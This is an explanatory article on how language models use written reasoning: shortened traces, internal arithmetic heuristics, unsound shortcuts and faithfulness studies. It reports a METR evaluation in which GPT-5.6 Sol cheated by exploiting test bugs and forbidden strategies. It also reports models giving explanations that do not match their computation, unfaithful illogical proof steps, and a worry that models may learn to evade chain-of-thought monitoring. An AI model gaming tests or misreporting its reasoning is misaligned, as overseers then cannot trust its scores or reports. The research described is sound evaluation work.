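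Some of this difference may come from how Alberghi and colleagues built the traces. When several routes had the same length, the trace extended them in random order. A layer-by-layer trace has many such choices. If six routes are equally likely to come next, even a perfect model can give each a probability of only 1/6, which adds $\log 6 \approx 1.8$ to the loss. This is part of the entropy term $H(h)$ from earlier, which training cannot reduce. Layer-by-layer traces in a fixed order, such as top to bottom, would better test whether efficiency itself makes a trace harder to learn from.

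The experiment also shows that a model can write many more steps than its examples contain. The model trained on random-order traces averaged 62 steps when it always chose the most likely token, compared with 43 in its training data. Sampling at moderately higher temperatures brought the length close to the training average and raised accuracy from 82% to as much as 87%.

These models had only 28.5 million parameters and learned an artificial language, so the result may not carry over to large models trained on ordinary text. If it does, it would be another reason polished human solutions are hard to imitate, since their next line is often hard to predict.

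### Cutting down traces written by models

Traces from reasoning models contain a lot of repetition, so developers have tried to shorten them before training on them. How they shorten them matters a great deal. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) shortened traces for 1,000 questions in different ways and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, MATH500 and the science test GPQA Diamond.

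| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 73.51% |
| Beginning only | 73.67% |
| End only | 71.83% |
| Beginning and end, without the middle | 75.19% |
| Steps chosen at random | 70.92% |
| Shortened by another language model | 60.08% |

Removing the middle of each trace, about 20% of the tokens in the standard setup, gave the best score. Most of the gain over complete traces came from AIME, which has only 30 problems, and scores on the other two tests rose by less than half a point. It is therefore safer to conclude that removing the middle did no harm than that it helped.

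The traces shortened by another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, lowered the score by more than 13 points. Unlike deleting part of a trace, summarizing it changes the wording and structure throughout, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that this disruption caused the drop. They also had less control over how much the summaries left out, so some of the drop may come from cutting too much.

A model trained on traces shortened by removing their middles was compared with a model trained on complete traces. It tended to write fewer tokens on problems where the complete-trace model wrote more than 15,000, and more tokens on problems where that model wrote less.

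Training can also leave out the reasoning traces entirely. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 of R1's responses, using either the full responses or only the replies that follow the reasoning. The student trained on full responses scored 37.6% on GPQA Diamond and wrote an average of 8,741 tokens. The student trained on replies alone scored 34.0% and wrote an average of 321 tokens. Without either kind of training, the model scored 29.0%, so training on replies alone gave more than half the improvement of training on full responses, with less than 4% as many tokens written.

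The best result came from mixing full reasoning traces with replies alone. The researchers kept R1's full reasoning for questions on which R1 and a conventional model had disagreed, which they took as a sign of difficulty, and used only the reply for the rest. When they told the resulting model to think carefully, it scored 38.9% with 7,562 tokens. Full traces were worth including for hard questions, but apparently not for easy ones.

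The same study found that choosing longer traces for training usually worked better than choosing traces at random. But harder questions tend to have longer traces, so the improvement may have come from the extra difficulty. The result therefore doesn't show that a longer trace for the same question is better.

### Do fewer written steps mean less computation?

A transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, because every token passes through the same layers. A trace with half as many tokens therefore takes about half as much computation to produce. But the model still has to do the work of the missing steps. In the two-step algebra solution, it has to divide by $C$, $A$ and $B$, or do something equivalent, while it writes the last line.

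Only one of the two kinds of hand-made example reduces the total work. A model that merges two additions still has to add all the digits, but it does more of the addition inside the network and writes less of it out. Leaving out a right turn followed by a left turn does remove work, because the direction the person faced in between doesn't affect the answer. Both shortcuts reduce the number of written steps, so counting steps can't distinguish them.

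A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing it out. With $L$ layers and $T$ tokens, it can do at most about $L \times T$ layers of computation in sequence, since each new token can build on the ones before it. If each step of a problem depends on the result of the last, cutting $T$ far enough will leave too few sequential layers to solve it. Alberghi and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers can solve a wider range of problems when they write longer traces. Extra tokens don't necessarily help, though, as the repeated steps in their experiment show.

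In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) train a model to do its reasoning steps internally. They start with a model that writes out its steps, then gradually remove the steps as training continues. If this succeeds, the model gives only an answer but may still be carrying out a long calculation, and someone reading its output could not tell whether it is.

A 2026 method instead trains a model to answer before its reasoning is complete. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, use two copies of the same reasoning model. The teacher writes a full trace $r$ for a question $x$ and gives an answer $y$. The student sees only the beginning of the trace, $\bar r$, cut off at a random point, and learns to give the same answer. The loss is

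$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(y \mid x, r) \,\|\, p_S(y \mid x, \bar r)\big)$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the answer. The loss covers only the answer, so nothing in it directly rewards the student for writing a shorter trace.

On GSM8K, with a limit of 128 reasoning tokens, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 26.31% to 63.53%. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, accuracy fell slightly, from 94.54% to 93.63%, but the trained model wrote an average of 247 tokens for each problem it got right, down from 783. In one example, the original model kept rechecking that 25 minus 5 is 20, while the trained model calculated it once.

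The model may have learned to do more of the calculation internally, or it may have learned to stop once it had the answer, which would reduce computation without making any more of it internal. The second explanation is plausible for at least some problems because the original traces contain repetition.

Later tokens matter more on harder problems. When Silvestri and Cetin trained and tested the same model on Dolci, a more difficult set, its accuracy at the 8,192-token limit fell from 34.21% to 24.16%. Its correct answers had traces about half as long as before, but it also solved fewer problems, and those may have been the easier ones. The training questions also mattered, since a version trained on GSM8K questions scored 39.34% on Dolci, higher than the original model.

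Some solutions are shorter because the model checks its work less. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) labelled each sentence in models' solutions by its role, such as planning, calculating or verifying. They found that methods for making reasoning more efficient mainly removed checks and the returns to earlier work that follow them, rather than shortening everything evenly. This does little harm when the first attempt is right, but when it is wrong, the model loses a chance to catch the mistake.

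### Is the length of a human solution a floor?

A model that imitated human solutions perfectly would write solutions as long as theirs on average. Its average could be shorter only if something favoured shorter solutions. Liu and colleagues' method does this by keeping short solutions that reach the right answer, much as a checker can raise accuracy by choosing among a model's attempts. A model can therefore learn to use fewer tokens than the human solutions if its training also selects for brevity.

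The evidence is weaker for problems with human-written solutions than for artificial tasks. Liu and colleagues also tried their method on GSM8K, training on problems whose written solutions had no more than four steps. On the 225 test problems with longer solutions, the model's average number of steps fell from 6.5 to 5.77 over five rounds. Accuracy barely changed, going from 61.33% to 60.44%, a difference of two problems. However, the model's intermediate steps often contained errors, and many of the problems seemed to need the full chain of reasoning.

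When Liu and colleagues let phi-3-mini skip up to four steps in algebra and continued for nine rounds, its accuracy on the hardest problems rose to more than 18%, but the number of steps levelled off, even though the task was artificial. How far a model can shorten its solutions seems to depend more on the problem and on how much the model can do reliably in one step than on the length of its first examples.

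Human solutions more often help models use fewer tokens than keep them from doing so. R1-Zero's traces grew long without any human examples to copy, while DAIL used expert solutions to make reasoning models more token-efficient.

The shortest solution can still be a poor example if it leaves out steps that the model can't do internally, as the didactic shortcuts in expert solutions do. This is a good reason to train on full and shortened solutions together, as Liu and colleagues did, and to use the model's own correct answers to find which steps it can skip.

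## When do models find shortcuts that people avoid?

Some shortcuts that models take are sound, but suit a network that processes many numbers at once better than a person who works one step at a time. Others are unsound because they reach the right answer without justifying it, or earn a high score without doing the task. A program that checks only the final answer would accept an unsound shortcut that a person marking the work would reject.

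### Replacing a long sequence of steps

Suppose a lamp starts off, and each instruction in a list is either 1, which flips the switch, or 0, which leaves it alone. To find out whether the lamp ends up on, a person would probably go through the list in order. The lamp is a simple *finite automaton*, a system with a fixed set of states whose next state depends only on the current state and the next input:

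$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the input at step $t$, $q_t$ is the state after it, and $\delta$ is the rule that gives the new state. Applying the formula directly to 100 instructions takes 100 steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer has far fewer than 100 layers, but each layer processes all the instructions at once.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues (not the team that studied step skipping) asked how such a network could still get the answer. They define a shortcut as a solution in which the number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. One shortcut for the lamp is to count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. A single transformer layer can do this because it can add up the whole list at once.

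Another shortcut is to combine neighbouring instructions. Two flips cancel out, so 1 and 1 become 0, while 1 and 0 become 1. Eight instructions then take three rounds:

| Round | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

The lamp ends up off. This takes seven combinations, so a person doing them one at a time would save almost nothing. A network can do all the combinations in a round at once, so it would need only seven rounds for 100 instructions.

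Liu, Ash and colleagues prove that combining works for every finite automaton. For many automata, including the lamp, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. But unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, no fixed number of layers is enough for a network of reasonable size to track the order of five cards through every possible series of rearrangements.

They also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of new sequences of the same kind right. The networks could not have memorised the answers, since they trained on at most a million sequences and the lamp alone has $2^{100}$ possible input sequences.

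Counting is a sound method, but the networks seem to have learned it only for familiar totals. In a random list of 100 instructions, the number of 1s is usually close to 50 and exceeds 70 only about once in 60,000 lists. A network that has to learn separately whether each total is odd or even therefore gets almost no training on rare totals. Accuracy dropped when Liu, Ash and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s or made the lists longer, which shows that a sound shortcut can fail outside the range in which a network learned it.

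### How models add and subtract

Children learn to add and subtract in columns, carrying or borrowing. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for a procedure like this inside four language models and found what they call a *bag of heuristics*, a large collection of simple rules that each recognise a pattern in the numbers.

One of their examples is how Llama 3 8B calculates 226 − 68. A neuron in one of the later layers activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. None of these neurons is enough to identify 158 alone, but their combined contributions are.

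Rough rules can combine to give an exact answer. For example, if one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results from 140 to 165, and a third favours numbers ending in 8, only 158 fits all three. The model's rules are less neat, since they raise scores by different amounts and don't rule anything out.

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. They matched 91% of these neurons to a rule they could describe, then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95% on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off the neurons for several relevant rules at once did much more damage. These results are good evidence that the model uses the rules.

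It is less clear that the rules amount to a sound method. The model makes mistakes even on numbers below 1,000, while column subtraction always works if a person does it correctly. When the model made mistakes, the relevant neurons were present but raised the correct answer's score slightly less.

How the model splits numbers into tokens may also matter. Llama 3 represents 226 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that column subtraction needs. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with a separate token for each digit may work differently.

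Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar combination of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models. When the model adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at the same time:

1. One path estimates the size of the sum and arrives at something near 92.
2. The other works out the last digit. It has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
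3. The model combines the two. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer.

No step carries a 1. The estimate already includes the extra ten, since adding only the tens digits would give 80. An estimate off by 6 could lead to 85 or 105, so the method works only if the estimate is close.

The same memorised rule for adding 6 and 9 is active in text that contains no written sum. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implied a starting point of 1959. When the researchers replaced the rule with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model was therefore applying a general rule rather than recalling this particular sum.

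However, when asked how it got 95, the model's explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned how to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The explanation describes a valid way to add the numbers, but there is no sign that the model used it. This evidence is limited because Anthropic's method captures only part of the computation, even on short prompts.

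### Right answers with wrong proofs

In Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, the shortcuts are unsound. The researchers studied correct answers from a model with 4 billion parameters that had learned maths through reinforcement learning, with rewards for the final answer alone. Four annotators helped sort the faulty solutions into six types:

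| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a condition | Dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing 1, 2 and 3 and concluding that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct result with no derivation | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be right | 18 |
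| Harmless error | Finding $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

Students make many of these mistakes in their homework, so people don't always avoid them. Miracle steps are stranger, because it isn't obvious where the correct result came from. To investigate, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults.

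The researchers think the model had probably memorised some answers during pretraining, which would explain how it could write a correct result after a failed derivation. But 64 guesses gave the model many chances to be right, and some of the guesses look more like estimates than memories. For one problem with the answer 809, the guesses included 807, 808 and 810. Whether it remembered or estimated the answer, the model could reach it without relying on its written steps.

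Stronger models made such mistakes too. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the small model had used unsound reasoning in every correct answer they had checked. GPT-5 gave 29 correct answers to these problems, 4 of them with faulty reasoning. o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, gave 25 correct answers, 12 of them with faulty reasoning. These problems seem especially likely to lead to shortcuts, so the rates of faulty reasoning would probably be lower on an ordinary test.

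*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains more than 5,000 model-written proofs graded by people. Requiring a correct proof as well as a correct answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%.

### Steps that a model would itself reject

A model could write a wrong proof because it can't recognize that a step is invalid. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for cases that are harder to explain this way. They used 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for university students, excluding those with easily guessed answers.

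The researchers took solutions with correct answers from six models and identified the steps on which each written argument depended. Another model then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, including whether it was clearly illogical and whether this was acknowledged in the solution. The researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand. They call a step that passed all these checks an *unfaithful illogical shortcut*.

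One problem is to find every positive whole number $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The only such $n$ is 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning mode, tried $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $c = 2$ for $n = 2$, which didn't work. It then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every $n$ above 1. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

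A real proof is not much longer. If $n$ is 3 or more, $a$, $b$ and $c$ must all be even, so halving them gives a smaller solution. If $n$ is 2, all three must be multiples of 3, so dividing them by 3 also gives a smaller solution. Positive whole numbers can't keep getting smaller forever, so no solution exists. The model's answer was right, but it didn't rule out a solution with larger numbers.

Conventional models used these shortcuts about 17 percentage points more often than reasoning models. Memorised solutions don't explain all of them, since the researchers confirmed 14 cases on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended. When models tried the affected problems again, 65% of the new solutions contained a shortcut, compared with a baseline of 18.8%, so shortcuts seem to be more likely on some problems than on others.

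### When breaking the rules raises the score

In maths, an unsound shortcut may still lead to the right answer. In some programming tests, a model can get a high score without producing a working solution. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI models, encountered this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. With METR's standard tools, it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. How METR treats these attempts changes the result enormously:

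| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest of the three estimates is nearly seven working weeks, as the news site Transformer points out in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the estimates robust. When the model cheated, the attempt didn't show whether it could have done the task properly, and leaving out those attempts removed all the data for some of the most informative long tasks.

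METR notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### What makes shortcuts more likely?

Regularities in the training data are one cause, but they can lead to both sound and unsound shortcuts. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always gives a number ending in 5, so a network can safely rely on that pattern. In the data behind e-SNLI, the word "nobody" often signals a contradiction, but only because of how people wrote the sentences. The loss rewards both patterns equally if they predict the training text equally well.

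Models can also pick up these patterns early. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an older language model, from different stages of its training. The earliest version they found to be good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, already relied on heuristics for it. They found no sign that the model had first used a different method and then dropped it.

The amount of computation needed also matters, because a model can do only so much without writing it out. The lamp needs one layer, while the more complex automata needed deeper networks. Adding two numbers below 1,000 also fits into a single pass, but a full solution to a competition problem usually doesn't. A model that can't derive the answer can then do little except recall it, estimate it or guess.

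Rewarding only the final answer can then reinforce whatever reasoning led to a correct one. Mang and colleagues tested this by rewarding a model according to a *rubric*, a list of what a sound solution to each problem should contain. This reduced miracle steps by 71% compared with training on final answers alone. On AIME 2024, the share of problems the model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

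But a reward for the final answer often favours sound reasoning too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that this is its usual effect. This is compatible with the finding that such a reward can favour shortcuts. If sound attempts at a problem succeed 60% of the time and jumps to a remembered answer succeed 10% of the time, training will mostly strengthen sound reasoning. On a harder problem, sound attempts might succeed 5% of the time and jumps 40% of the time, so training will mostly strengthen the jumps.

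Models can also take unsound shortcuts without being trained on answer-only rewards. Arcuschin and colleagues found these shortcuts more often in models without such training than in models with it. They still expect the problem to persist, because answer-only rewards don't require a model to justify its steps or admit when it has skipped one.

Pressure for short traces is the condition with the weakest evidence. The transformers in the automata experiments had to answer without writing any intermediate steps, and they learned shortcuts. Transformers trained to write each state in turn and to attend mainly to recent tokens learned the step-by-step method, and they stayed accurate on longer lists and on lists with unusual proportions of 1s. In the Putnam study, the conventional models also had less room to reason than the reasoning models, but the two groups differed in their training too.

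Letting a model reason for longer doesn't always help. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 tokens to 64,000, its answers to simple factual questions became slightly more inconsistent. It had often declined to answer for lack of information at the lower limit, but at the higher one it sometimes went on to invent reasons for an answer.

### Do human rationales suppress unsound shortcuts or hide them?

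Written steps can suppress a shortcut when the model needs them to reach its answer. The clearest case is the step-by-step training on automata, after which the networks succeeded on the inputs where counting had failed. However, those steps were computer-generated and complete, whereas human rationales often skip steps.

The addition example shows how a rationale can hide a shortcut. Learning from people how to describe carrying did not make the model carry when it added. It gave the explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. A model that writes out each column before answering may well use what it has written.

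Even reasoning that comes before an answer can be misleading. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in one of them it correctly explained that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model still answered no in 126 of 200. In one of those answers, it explained that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart.

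Each argument sounds reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that something other than the stated reasons influenced the answers. The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. Under a strict standard, the rate of inconsistency was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning limit. Different wording may lead a model to recall different facts, which would explain some of these cases. In others, the model used the same facts and changed only its argument.

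A version of Llama with only pretraining was inconsistent on 3.25% of the pairs, compared with 2.09% for a related version with further training, so fine-tuning on conversations is not the only source of this behaviour. A model can apparently learn from ordinary text to write a plausible argument for either side. None of these studies compares otherwise identical models with and without training on human rationales, so they can't show how much of the behaviour comes from rationales.

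Checking the written steps as well as the answer is a more direct way to discourage unsound shortcuts, but a model can learn to satisfy that check too. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a reward for each sentence of reasoning that agrees with a source text. The model began to write sentences that were correct but added nothing, so the researchers had to introduce a penalty for repetition.

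Penalising a model for admitting to a shortcut could be worse, since the model could leave out the admission and still take the shortcut. METR therefore considers it a good sign that OpenAI did not train GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought. It adds that it might become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

A stronger test is to change the problem so that the shortcut gives a wrong answer. In the Putnam example, changing the 3 to a 2 gives $2a^n + 2b^n = 4c^n$, which has the solution $a = b = c = 1$ for every $n$. A model that again tried only $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $c = 2$ for $n = 2$ would find that these values don't work and could wrongly conclude that no solution exists.

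## Does a correct answer mean that the written reasoning is valid?

A small model trained on valid traces almost always writes a valid trace when it correctly answers a problem like those in its training data. On harder problems, nearly a third of its correct answers follow invalid traces. Other models get many answers right even after training on problems paired with traces from different problems. Researchers found this by building problems for which a program can check every step of a trace, which is rarely possible when traces are in ordinary English.

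### Problems with a known structure

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a set, iGSM, as an artificial counterpart to GSM8K. A program chooses some quantities, decides which depend on which, writes a sentence for each stated quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds a question. To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. For example, 21 + 18 is 39, which becomes 16.

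The manatee problem mentioned earlier comes from iGSM. It states four facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh contains. The reference solution has five steps:

1. Ilea per manatee: 18
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
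3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14

The solution leaves out the walruses because the answer doesn't depend on them. Each step here counts as one operation, and researchers make problems harder by adding operations.

The generator records which quantities depend on which, so a program can check a trace against the problem. The program checks that the trace defines every symbol before using it, uses the right quantities in each step, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the quantity in the question. It checks the final answer separately. The program doesn't check how a step combines its quantities, so a trace that multiplies the wrong pairs can pass these checks and still lead to a wrong answer.

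### The evidence that small models plan

Ye and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 from scratch on iGSM problems with up to 15 operations. The models solved about 99% of new problems of the same difficulty and stayed fairly accurate on harder ones. The models can't have done this by memorising solutions, because the test problems had different solution structures from the training problems.

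The models also wrote almost no unnecessary steps. A person might plan the manatee solution on scratch paper by working backward from the question, but the models went straight to the first step. Ye and colleagues concluded that the models computed which quantities the solution required before writing it.

To look for this plan, they used *probing*, which tests whether a simple classifier can read a fact from a network's internal activity:

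1. Freeze the trained model and give it a problem and its question.
2. Add the name of one quantity, such as the number of walruses per estuary.
3. Train a classifier on the activity in the last layer to predict whether the answer depends on that quantity. A small adjustment to the model's input helps it handle the added name.
4. Repeat this with an untrained network, to check that the classifier isn't learning the task by itself.

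Before the model had written any steps, the classifier was 99.8% accurate on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on problems with 23.

A second probe tested whether one quantity depended on another. It was more than 99% accurate even for quantities that the answer didn't need, although no training solution requires this information. Ye and colleagues describe this as a skill beyond human reasoning, because people usually work backward from the question and ignore everything else. They cite earlier work for this claim about people and did not test human subjects themselves.

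A simpler explanation, that the network is preparing for a question it hasn't seen yet, accounts for only part of this. When the question comes last, the network has to process the facts first, so it helps to work out how all of them are related. But the probe was still about 98% accurate or better when the question came first.

Probing shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Ye and colleagues have some evidence that it does. When a model wrote an unneeded step, the probe had usually misclassified the quantity in that step as needed, although its overall accuracy was about 90% or more. A stronger test would be to change the model's internal activity and see whether the solution changes too, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic.

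### Correct answers after invalid traces

Ye and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every step was valid, so their scores don't show how often a correct answer followed an invalid trace. Puduppully and colleagues scored answers and traces separately. They trained the same kind of model, with 124 million parameters, only on valid traces of at most 15 operations, and tested it on 4,096 problems at each level.

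| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid traces | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, 384 contained no error in form or arithmetic. A reader could find the errors in these only by comparing each trace with its problem. Most of the others did not follow the required format, for example because they contained an undefined symbol.

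In 377 of the 384, a step used the wrong quantity. The answer could still be correct for several reasons:

- In 234 traces, the mistake didn't change the value of the step, often because the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one.
- In 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.
- In 20, the wrong value affected later steps, but the final answer still matched.
- In 4, the model never used the wrong value again.

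One problem required the model to multiply the number of mitral valves in a cheetah by the number of cells in each valve. The model used the number of cells in a different organ, but its answer of zero was still correct because the cheetah in this problem had no mitral valves.

The 31.6% is not a good estimate of how often other models reach correct answers through bad reasoning. Zeros are unusually common in iGSM, where about 15% of the problems have the answer 0, and errors would disappear this way less often in ordinary maths. The checker also counts it as an error to confuse two equal quantities, such as the manatees and salivary glands in the manatee problem, even when the problem says they are equal. Some of the 234 traces may therefore contain harmless substitutions.

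Correct answers predicted valid traces much less reliably than valid traces predicted correct answers. At 23 operations, 94% of valid traces led to correct answers, but so did 32% of invalid ones.

Puduppully and colleagues' model was also weaker than the original. At 23 operations, it gave a correct answer with a valid trace on 39.7% of problems, while Ye and colleagues had reported 76.8%. A more accurate model might write fewer invalid traces at this level, though the gap between answer accuracy and trace validity could reappear on harder problems. Training for twice as long barely changed the result.

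### Are short solutions evidence of planning?

The models may have left out unneeded steps because their training solutions did. To test this, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on valid traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. This model learned from its examples how much to include. At 15 operations, only 40% of its traces contained no unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

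The longer traces may have helped on problems with more operations. The model trained on them was less accurate than the other model at 15 operations (86.5% versus 98.8%) but more accurate at 23 (68.7% versus 58.0%). A second run of each gave the same ranking at 23 operations. This may be because calculating every quantity gave the model practice with longer solutions.

The questions in iGSM could also make a model seem to plan. Every training question asks about the end of a chain of calculations, such as the number of organs per marsh. A model that always calculated to the end of the chain would appear to choose the steps it needed.

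Puduppully and colleagues therefore changed only the problem's question. If the manatee problem asks only for the number of salivary glands, the solution can stop at step 3. The model tended to go on and calculate the number of organs, but almost never calculated the number of walruses. It seems to have carried these extra steps over from the question the problem would normally have asked.

On problems generated with 20 operations, changing the question raised the share of correct answers with unneeded steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. When each problem had more irrelevant facts, the same change raised the share from 1.3% to 9.6%. Puduppully and colleagues see this as a failure to choose the necessary steps. But more than 90% of the traces for correctly answered questions had no unneeded steps, which is hard to explain if the model always calculated to the end of the chain. The model seems to have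 adapted to most of the new questions, with a bias towards the kind it had trained on.

### Traces that belong to other problems

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. In one experiment, they kept each problem's answer but replaced its trace with one from another problem. In another, they shuffled the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the rest readable. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer.

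| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 20 | Exactly 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

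The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. On a problem about how many bones a shark had, it wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, each ending in zero. It then gave the correct answer, 11, which can't have come from those lines.

But the swapped traces didn't help either, since the model with no trace did better. The 81.7% score is high because the test contains many short problems, which a model can solve without writing out any steps. On problems with 11 operations, the model trained on swapped traces scored 30% and the model with no trace scored 49%. Beyond 15 operations, both did little better than a program that always answers 0, which would score about 15%.

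With the first 30% of the trace's sentences shuffled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as with no trace. None of its traces passed the checker, so a trace can help a model even if it isn't a valid derivation.

However, the checker rejects the whole trace if any part is unreadable. The rest of the trace may still contain useful calculations, which can refer to symbols and numbers in the shuffled part. The model may also work out the first few steps of a longer solution internally, since without any trace, a model solved every test problem with up to four operations. This would explain why shuffling the first 10% of sentences barely hurt performance.

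Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and their data artificial, and that the results may not apply to the most advanced systems. They also did not measure faithfulness, so their experiments can't rule out that a model reasoned soundly internally while writing an invalid trace.

### Why do swapped traces help in mazes?

The swapped-trace experiment follows earlier work on mazes by Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University. Kambhampati also co-wrote the iGSM re-examination, so the two studies are not fully independent.

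Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A*, the search algorithm that Searchformer's developers also used. A* gives each cell a score:

$$f = g + h$$

Here $g$ is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and $h$ is what the number of steps from the cell to the goal would be if there were no walls. A cell 4 steps from the start and at least 6 from the goal scores 4 + 6 = 10. The algorithm always explores the available cell with the lowest score next. A program can check whether a trace follows these rules, for instance whether the trace ever explores a wall.

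The researchers trained one pair of models on winding mazes with no loops and another pair on grids with randomly placed walls. Within each pair, one model trained on correct traces and the other on traces from different mazes. They also tested both pairs on cave-like grids, which neither pair had trained on. The table shows how often each model found a path to the goal.

| Training grids | Test grids | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
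|---|---|---|---|
| Winding mazes | Winding mazes | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Winding mazes | Caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

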